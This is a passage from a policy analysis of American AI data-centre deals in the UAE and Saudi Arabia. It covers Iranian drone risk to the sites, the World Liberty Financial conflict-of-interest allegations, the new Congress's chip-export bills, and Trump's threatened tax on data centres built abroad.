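Those are good results for an air-defence system, but there were still 403 impacts in less than ten weeks, an average of about six a day. For the owner of a data centre, the important number is the chance that at least one weapon in an attack gets through. If the defenders stop each drone with probability *p*, independently of the others, that chance is 1 − *p*ⁿ for an attack by *n* drones.

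Suppose Iran sends 20 drones at one site and the defenders have a 95 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 percent. The table shows the same calculation for smaller and larger attacks, and for a better defence.

| Drones sent at one site | At least one gets through, 95% interception | At least one gets through, 99% interception |
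|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

Defenders would have to stop about 99.5 percent of drones to keep the chance of at least one getting through in a 20-drone attack below 10 percent. Iran can also send far more than 20 drones, having launched more than 200 times that number up to 6 May.

The calculation is simplified, and the true risk to a particular site could be higher or lower. Soliman's rates are averages over every kind of target, and a government would probably defend a prized AI campus better than a warehouse. But a large attack can overwhelm the defenders, making each extra drone more likely to get through than the last.

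The outcomes are also not really independent, because a failed radar or an empty launcher lets several drones through together. In an extreme case, the defence might work perfectly in 95 percent of attacks and fail completely in the other 5 percent. The average interception rate would be the same, and the chance of any hit would fall from 64 to 5 percent, but all 20 drones would get through when the defence failed. An owner might reasonably fear 20 hits at once more than an occasional single hit.

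A single hit could stop a campus working without destroying it. Data centres depend on cooling units and generators that stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy told the Financial Times, in a remark Kahn quotes, that disabling part of the cooling system could shut a site down completely. The damage in Bahrain shows that even a near miss can be enough. At the rate estimated earlier for a site with new chips, a month offline would cost a 200 MW site nearly $400 million in revenue, far more than 20 drones would cost Iran.

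Saudi Arabia also faces attacks from Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen. In October they attacked Riyadh's international airport on five consecutive days. They hit the same passenger terminal on the last two days, and the first of those strikes killed 12 people. A data centre is about as large and as easy to find as an airport terminal, and the kingdom has strong reasons to defend both. On 4 December Saudi Arabia was still reporting that it had intercepted Houthi missiles aimed at the capital.

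### What better protection would cost

Gulf governments could place air-defence batteries around the largest data-centre campuses, or rely on the national systems that already protect cities, refineries and military bases. Soliman thinks defending a whole country may cost more than defending selected sites. The analyst Jesse Marks favours treating data centres like the refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states have long protected (Jones 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). Either choice uses interceptors that cities and oil facilities also need. By July, concern about dwindling munitions was reportedly restraining American plans.

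Building underground would make a site much harder to damage. The owner of an American bunker company told Jones that it costs more than $2,000 a square foot, twice as much as building above ground, and takes more than three years. He estimated that an underground shelter for an average data centre would cost about $200 million. That is under 3 percent of the estimated $7.6 billion cost of Stargate UAE's first phase, though a shelter for that project might need to be larger. Time is a greater obstacle than cost, because speed is one of the Gulf's main attractions. An underground site would take about twice as long to build as the first two Stargate buildings did. It would also be harder to cool and expand.

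Copying data to another region is the cheapest safeguard, according to the computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu. It protects customers' records and companies' models, but not the chips. It also conflicts with rules that require government data to stay inside a country. RUSI sees this conflict as a problem for the idea that a state makes its digital services safer by keeping them within its borders.

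Emirati officials have reportedly chosen to spread the rest of the Abu Dhabi project over several sites, which limits what one attack can destroy. But without one large block of chips, the project is less useful for training the biggest models, and air defenders have more places to cover.

None of these measures protects the connections between the Gulf and its customers. Kahn reports that seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Rezaei's October threat included cables. If cables were cut, an undamaged campus built to serve users in India or East Africa could still be unable to reach many of them.

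### Building plans after the strikes

The war has not stopped the Gulf projects. Khazna finished the first two Stargate UAE buildings by early December, about when Epoch AI had expected, and Humain announced its latest programme with Nvidia in October. According to Soliman, Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund would go ahead.

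Soliman cites Ukraine, South Korea and Taiwan to argue that states under threat tend to invest more in a strategic industry. That may well describe the Gulf governments, which see AI as part of their countries' future after oil. The argument applies less well to American companies, which can build their next data centre in Texas or Finland. In May, Soliman found most of them silent about their plans and some waiting to see how the war developed, though industry contacts told him that projects could speed up again once the outlook was clearer.

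Gulf money reduces the risk for these companies. When a Gulf fund pays for the building and an Emirati company owns the chips, the American tenant loses computing time in an Iranian strike but little capital. This arrangement gives G42 more control over Stargate UAE but also exposes it to more of the war risk.

The buildings completed in 2026 are weak evidence that the strikes deterred nobody, because their owners had committed to them before the war and abandoning a half-finished data centre is expensive. The later gigawatts of capacity are a better test, because companies can still decline to rent them. Insurance will also affect that choice. Ordinary commercial property policies generally exclude war damage, so owners need separate cover, and Stephen N R notes that new attacks could make insurance more expensive.

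### Whether Washington protected the Gulf

Gulf governments have in turn questioned whether the United States is reliable. In June 2026, Nakhoul described Gulf confidence in US protection as "deeply shaken" in *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war*, citing regional sources, diplomats and analysts. A senior Gulf government source said the situation was unequivocally worse than before the war, according to Ynet's *Iran survives ‘Epic Fury,’ leaving Gulf states exposed and questioning US protection* (2026). The Middle East scholar Fawaz Gerges said more Gulf rulers now realise they cannot depend on the United States.

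In a narrow military sense, American protection worked fairly well. Most missiles and drones did not get through, and the United States supplied the interceptors Saudi Arabia needed. Pavithran and colleagues report that by December more than 4,000 commercial ships had crossed Hormuz under American protection, including tankers carrying over two billion barrels of Gulf oil.

The Gulf states' main complaint is about American judgement. The United States and Israel started a war that led Iran to attack Gulf cities and energy facilities, and Washington then negotiated its own terms with Tehran. American defences that shoot down 95 percent of incoming drones are less reassuring if American decisions helped cause the attacks. The Times reports that Saudi officials have become more doubtful that the United States would protect them or act sensibly in another conflict.

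So far these doubts have led the Gulf states to seek more protection without giving up American weapons or chips. Nakhoul's sources described a shift towards accommodation with Iran, and Saudi Arabia keeps direct channels to Iran open. Saudi Arabia also signed a defence pact with Qatar at the start of December, according to *Middle East conflict* by Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues. Closer ties with Iran could make the data centres safer by removing a reason to attack them, but Iran could also demand that the Gulf states limit what the US military does on their territory.

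### Loyal hosts and exposed sites

Supporters of the Gulf deals can fairly say that the war showed the two countries' loyalty to the United States. The UAE helped the United States and kept building with American companies despite Iranian attacks. Saudi Arabia did much the same but set a limit when it thought Washington was about to restart the fighting. But neither country had to act against China, and both had their own reasons to oppose Iran.

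Critics reply that Iranian drones hit American data centres and that a more loyal host could not have prevented this. Loyalty may even have increased the danger, because the more openly a Gulf state fights alongside the United States, the more reason Iran has to strike what the two have built together. Saudi officials complained about Emirati attacks on Iran because they expected Iran to retaliate against the region's energy facilities, and they refused the use of their airspace in May for a similar reason.

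A threat to the data centres is also more believable from Iran than from the UAE in one respect. The UAE would lose revenue, investors and future chips if it shut down Stargate UAE, while Iran would lose none of these. Fear of retaliation may still restrain Tehran, but that depends on the course of the war, not on the terms of an AI contract. American companies could manage without the little compute they have in the Gulf today. If the whole Abu Dhabi campus opens by 2030, an Iranian attack that destroyed all of it could set American AI back by about four weeks, and the UAE could not remove that risk by being a better partner.

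## How constant is US policy toward the Gulf?

The United States and Israel decided to start the war, and the chip deals also depend on American decisions. The US wants the UAE and Saudi Arabia to build expensive sites around American chips, so both governments have to judge whether the next president will continue to allow the sales.

### Executive decisions and ten-year projects

Nearly everything the two states have obtained since May 2025 came from the executive branch acting alone. The framework with the UAE, which the U.S. Department of Commerce calls the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, is an agreement between two governments, not a treaty approved by the Senate. The November 2025 approvals were export licences, and the July 2026 exemption is a Bureau of Industry and Security regulation. A later president could withdraw any of them by similar executive action.

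US policy toward the Gulf has shifted when new presidents took office. Biden's officials paused Trump's F-35 sale to the UAE, and Trump's officials scrapped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule four months after it came out. Between November 2023 and July 2026, a chip buyer in Abu Dhabi had to plan for four sets of US export rules: licences for every large order, national caps, licences without caps, and an exemption for named buyers.

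An AI campus takes years to build and pay off. If the Abu Dhabi project runs for ten years from its announcement in May 2025, it will have to last through the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032. If the first gigawatt is complete in mid-2028, its newest chips will be about six months old when the next president takes office. Those chips will need replacing between 2031 and 2033, and most of the chips for the other four gigawatts will have to be bought under that president or a later one.

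The risk adds up over such a period. If each presidential election brought a one-in-four chance that the winner would cut off supply, the chance of supply continuing after both elections would be 0.75², or about 56 percent. The one-in-four figure is only an illustration, and the true chance of a complete cut-off is probably lower. Tighter conditions are much more likely, and they could still leave a campus that needs hundreds of thousands of chips half empty.

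Investors can protect themselves by building in stages and waiting to see who wins the 2028 presidential election. That would delay the later gigawatts, the part of the plan that could matter most to American computing power.

Inconsistent policy also weakens US leverage, because G42 has less reason to accept American monitoring if it believes a new president might end sales anyway.

Humain is more vulnerable to an unannounced delay because it still needs licences. But the president's opponents have a stronger motive to reopen the Emirati deal, because it is at the centre of a dispute about his family.

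### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024. Their co-founders were Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's envoy to the Middle East, and Witkoff's sons. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an entity linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of the company for a reported $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase on 31 January 2026.

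Senate Banking Democrats compiled details of the deal from press reports. Weeks before it, two entities called Aryam Investment 1, both associated with Tahnoon, were set up in Delaware and Abu Dhabi. The Trump family's entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million, together about 44 percent of the price. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

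MGX's $2 billion investment in Binance also brought business to World Liberty, because MGX paid in USD1, a World Liberty currency designed to be worth one dollar. The issuer of such a currency backs it with ordinary dollars and earns interest on them for as long as customers keep the currency. Bloomberg calculated that a 4 percent return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, and that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of it.

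House Democrats make a stronger allegation than Senate Democrats. House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026), which came out eleven days before the Journal's story, alleges a "corrupt digital kickback scheme" in which a foreign government paid World Liberty and then received access to top-end chips. The Senate report lists ten policy actions that benefited the UAE and says they "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

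The White House denies any conflict of interest. Trump told The New York Times in January 2026 that he had no issue with his family's foreign business deals. The following month, Jacob Helberg of the State Department defended the chip sales before Congress, saying officials had done thorough due diligence on G42. His assurance concerns whether American chips will reach China, so even if it is correct, it doesn't settle whether Tahnoon's money helped G42 get them.

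The ten actions on the Senate list are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Ending the Diffusion Rule removed caps for about 120 countries. The Saudi company Humain won approval for as many chips as G42 on the same day, though Saudi Arabia is not known to own any of World Liberty. The US government had also approved chip exports to a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE the December before Tahnoon's purchase, according to MEED's *AI chip restriction may slow down GCC data centre boom*. Saudi Arabia is an imperfect comparison, however, because Gulf governments have had other dealings with Trump's family and envoys, in property and asset management as well as cryptocurrency.

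Some decisions fit the allegation better. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against Binance in May 2025, weeks after World Liberty announced the MGX deal, and Trump pardoned Binance's founder that October. The July 2026 export rule, which is not among the ten actions, singles out MGX for favourable review. In response, Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*.

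The timing of the payments and the overlap of personnel are fairly well documented, although much of the detail comes from one newspaper's investigation. Nobody has publicly shown that an official promised chips in return for money, or that the administration would have decided differently without the money. The wish to sell American technology and attract Gulf capital could by itself explain the chip deal. But the president's family was in business with the man whose company his administration was assessing. That is a conflict of interest even if there was no secret bargain, and it alone gives a successor grounds to review the results.

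### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, with as many as 56 Senate seats and around 260 in the House. AGSI's *What Do the U.S. Midterm Results Mean for the Gulf States?* (2026) calls the result the largest midterm margin since 1974 and cites polling in which three-quarters of voters said the Iran war was a major factor. Republicans control the committees until the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027.

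The Washington Post reported eleven days after the vote that Gulf governments were "preparing with dread" for inquiries into alleged corruption around Trump. Democrats had warned Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar that investigations were coming, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Middle East Monarchies Brace for Trump Corruption Probe* (2026). AGSI expects most of the blame to fall on Trump's circle but thinks the Gulf states' reputations could suffer too.

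From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena World Liberty, its American banks and the Delaware entity, and can call officials to testify. They cannot force Tahnoon to appear or obtain records held only in Abu Dhabi. Becoming a US company by its April 2027 deadline would also expose G42 to the new Congress's subpoenas.

Congress has less direct control over the exports themselves because, as Hancock notes, the executive branch issues the licences. Congress could change the law, but Trump could veto that, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would need about 11 Republican votes in the Senate and 30 in the House. They are unlikely to repeal the July rule while Trump is president, unless they can attach the repeal to a bill he needs to sign.

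They can still make approvals slower and more embarrassing. An official who expects to defend a licence at a televised hearing has a reason to ask for stricter terms or delay the decision. Some Republicans are applying similar pressure. In early December, senators voted to subpoena Lutnick if he skipped a 17 December hearing about Nvidia chips in China, and Republican Senator Tom Cotton planned to pursue an investigation of Nvidia even if it implicated Trump.

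Although the election produced a Congress more suspicious of the Gulf, it also helped the Gulf's case in one respect. Voters were angry about data centres at home, and their opposition may make American companies depend more on the Gulf. AGSI estimates that the backlash could in effect halt up to a third of planned American capacity. Under the earlier assumptions for 2030, cutting American companies' compute outside the Gulf by a third would raise the Gulf's share from 8 to about 11 percent. Losing all the Gulf compute would set American AI back by about nine weeks instead of six. Both figures are upper estimates, since some of the capacity in those assumptions is already running.

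### Three chip bills in the defence package

Members of both parties who want to keep chips from China are pushing the most immediate changes in export law. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three such measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, over Beijing's objections (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so any measure in the final text is very likely to become law.

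Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to include them in the defense bill. Negotiators had not released the final text as of 4 December. The table gives the main provisions as Faisal describes them, with their probable effects on the Gulf.

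| Bill | Main provisions | Probable effect in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, targets Chinese remote access, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced-chip sales | Limits the customers that G42 and Humain can serve, and could expose Humain's licences to a vote |
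| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Makes missing chips easier to detect in both states |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines in China, and gives partner countries 150 days to align their controls | Makes it harder for Huawei to produce chips it could offer the Gulf |

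The remote-access provision of the AI OVERWATCH Act would partly overlap with the rule BIS issued in November. A later administration would find it harder to drop the restriction if it were in a statute, which should help Gulf companies plan and make it more difficult for Chinese firms to rent computing power from them.

The 30-day window could affect the two states very differently. Approved buyers in the UAE do not need to apply for a licence, so they would escape the review unless the final text also covers exempt sales. Applications from Saudi Arabia's Humain might be subject to it. If members of Congress could block a licence only with a resolution that the president may veto, as with arms sales, they would rarely succeed. A 30-day wait would also be short compared with the six months the UAE waited for its first delivery to G42.

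The Chip Security Act would probably do the most to ease American doubts about the Gulf. A legal tracking requirement would not depend on G42's goodwill, and it could also cover the chips Emirati ministries can now buy. Warren, who supports all three bills, told the hearing on 3 December that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". But tags would not reveal a Chinese company that rents the chips through a front company.

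On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Core42 and Humain's cloud service seem to be neoclouds of this kind.

As Faisal describes them, none of the three bills would cap sales to the UAE or Saudi Arabia or repeal the July rule. They may even make the Gulf deals more durable, because a future president could point to legal safeguards instead of relying on G42's promises.

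### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang, who had led the campaign to sell Nvidia's chips to governments, stepped down as chief executive in November 2026. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them*, reports that he had admitted to an affair with a woman alleged to be a Chinese spy. It had also recently emerged that Nvidia processors had reached China despite US restrictions. Huang acknowledged the smuggling when senators questioned him on 3 December.

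Mohammed Soliman told Hancock that Nvidia's ties to the Gulf were "pretty solid and institutional", because the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments. He thought Huang's departure would slow the relationship but not change its direction. Sam Winter-Levy expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, check more carefully who uses its chips, and announce fewer large new deals.

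Soliman is probably right about existing orders, but agreements between governments can change when either government's policy does. Gulf buyers also have little commercial leverage over Nvidia, so a new chief executive under investigation in Congress could fill their orders last at little cost to the company.

Losing Huang's advocacy in Washington may matter more to Gulf governments than any change inside Nvidia. Their more immediate concern, according to Hancock, is whether the scandal will make officials reluctant to approve further exports. Trump has not turned against Huang, and said on 20 November that he would love to see him get "a second chance".

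### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

At a news conference, Trump said, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." He then said that they could do so but would face "a tremendous tax" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He said the reason was that "China will take all of them", and added that he had not yet told his own officials.

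Trump mentioned a proposed data centre in Finland and said his administration would not let it go ahead. News accounts do not report him mentioning the UAE or Saudi Arabia. He gave no tax rate, start date or list of companies, and Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026) reports that he did not explain how he would enforce the policy. His threat therefore applied to American companies building anywhere abroad, with no stated exception for the Gulf.

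Trump may not be able to impose the tax as proposed, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to impose federal taxes (Bragg 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). But his Commerce Department decides who can export advanced chips, so it could achieve the same result without Congress by removing the eight American companies from the list of approved buyers in the UAE.

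A tax would also affect some Gulf projects much more than others. It would clearly apply to Microsoft's sites in the UAE and Amazon's planned zone in Saudi Arabia, but it might not apply to Stargate UAE, because OpenAI is probably only a tenant there. The tax would therefore give American companies a reason to rent from Gulf owners instead of building for themselves. That would give the hosts more control over the computing power and make it harder for Washington to police Chinese access.

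The regional press saw both risk and opportunity in Trump's tax threat. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) said the threat added policy risk to $153 billion of planned data centres in the region. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggested that American uncertainty could give Gulf technology companies an edge. An edge in owning buildings and cloud services is plausible, but the companies would still need American chips.

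Trump's remark showed a contradiction that had been in his policy from the start. His adviser Sriram Krishnan defended the 2025 deals by saying, "We want American AI to spread." Nine current and former US officials told The New York Times at the time that they were worried, partly because the world's largest data centres might be in the Middle East by the end of the decade (Oman Observer's *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?*). Eighteen months later, Trump made a similar complaint about data centres abroad in general.

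He was also speaking after an election in which data centres had been a liability for his party. According to a count cited by Bragg, voters favoured limits in 52 of 53 local and state ballot measures on data centres in 2026. Trump wants communities to accept data centres and demand money from the developers. The day before his remarks, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines and sent it to the House. If the bill becomes law and works, American companies will need Gulf electricity less.

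In July, the Trump administration let eight American companies install unlimited chips in the UAE. In November, Trump proposed punishing American companies for building abroad. He may never act on the threat, but it should worry anyone planning a campus in the Gulf, because it came from the president who made the deals and shows that US policy could change even without a change of party.

### Whether support crosses party lines

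Emirati officials present the partnership as stronger than any one administration. *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says* (Combs, 2026) reported on 20 October that the ambassador considered it "stronger and more determined than ever". He was speaking two weeks before the midterms and a month before Trump's tax threat, so his confidence is weak evidence of how Abu Dhabi judges its position now. After the vote, Al-Monitor found Gulf ties with Washington on "far shakier ground" than a year earlier.

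Even so, the partnership seems to have support in both parties. Biden made the UAE a Major Defense Partner, and his officials helped shape Microsoft's investment in G42. His Diffusion Rule would have allowed hundreds of thousands of chips into the region, with limits on who owned them. Leading Democrats' first objection to the May 2025 deals was that the deals lacked "clear and enforceable protections" against China, according to a report carried by the Texas television station KVIA. Democrats may therefore accept deals that include such protections.

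Suspicion of the deals also crosses party lines. A Republican committee chair asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42 in 2024, and Republicans are leading the effort to put the three chip bills into law. Some of the Democrats elected in November object to the Gulf governments' human rights records, a concern that better chip tracking would not address. AGSI mentions Abdul El-Sayed, the first Muslim elected to the Senate, as one of several progressives who make this criticism.

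A Democratic president would therefore be more likely to tighten the terms than to end the sales. The tighter terms might resemble the Diffusion Rule's, which American companies could tolerate fairly easily. G42 would lose much more, because its plans depend on buying chips in its own name without a fixed limit.

AGSI advises the Gulf states to widen their contacts in Washington and institutionalize relations before the 2028 election, which prediction markets gave the Democrats a 66 percent chance of winning. For the UAE, the most useful step would be to accept published terms on Chinese customers, monitoring and ownership while Trump is in office. A Democratic administration could keep such an agreement without having to defend how the Trump family's business partner obtained it.
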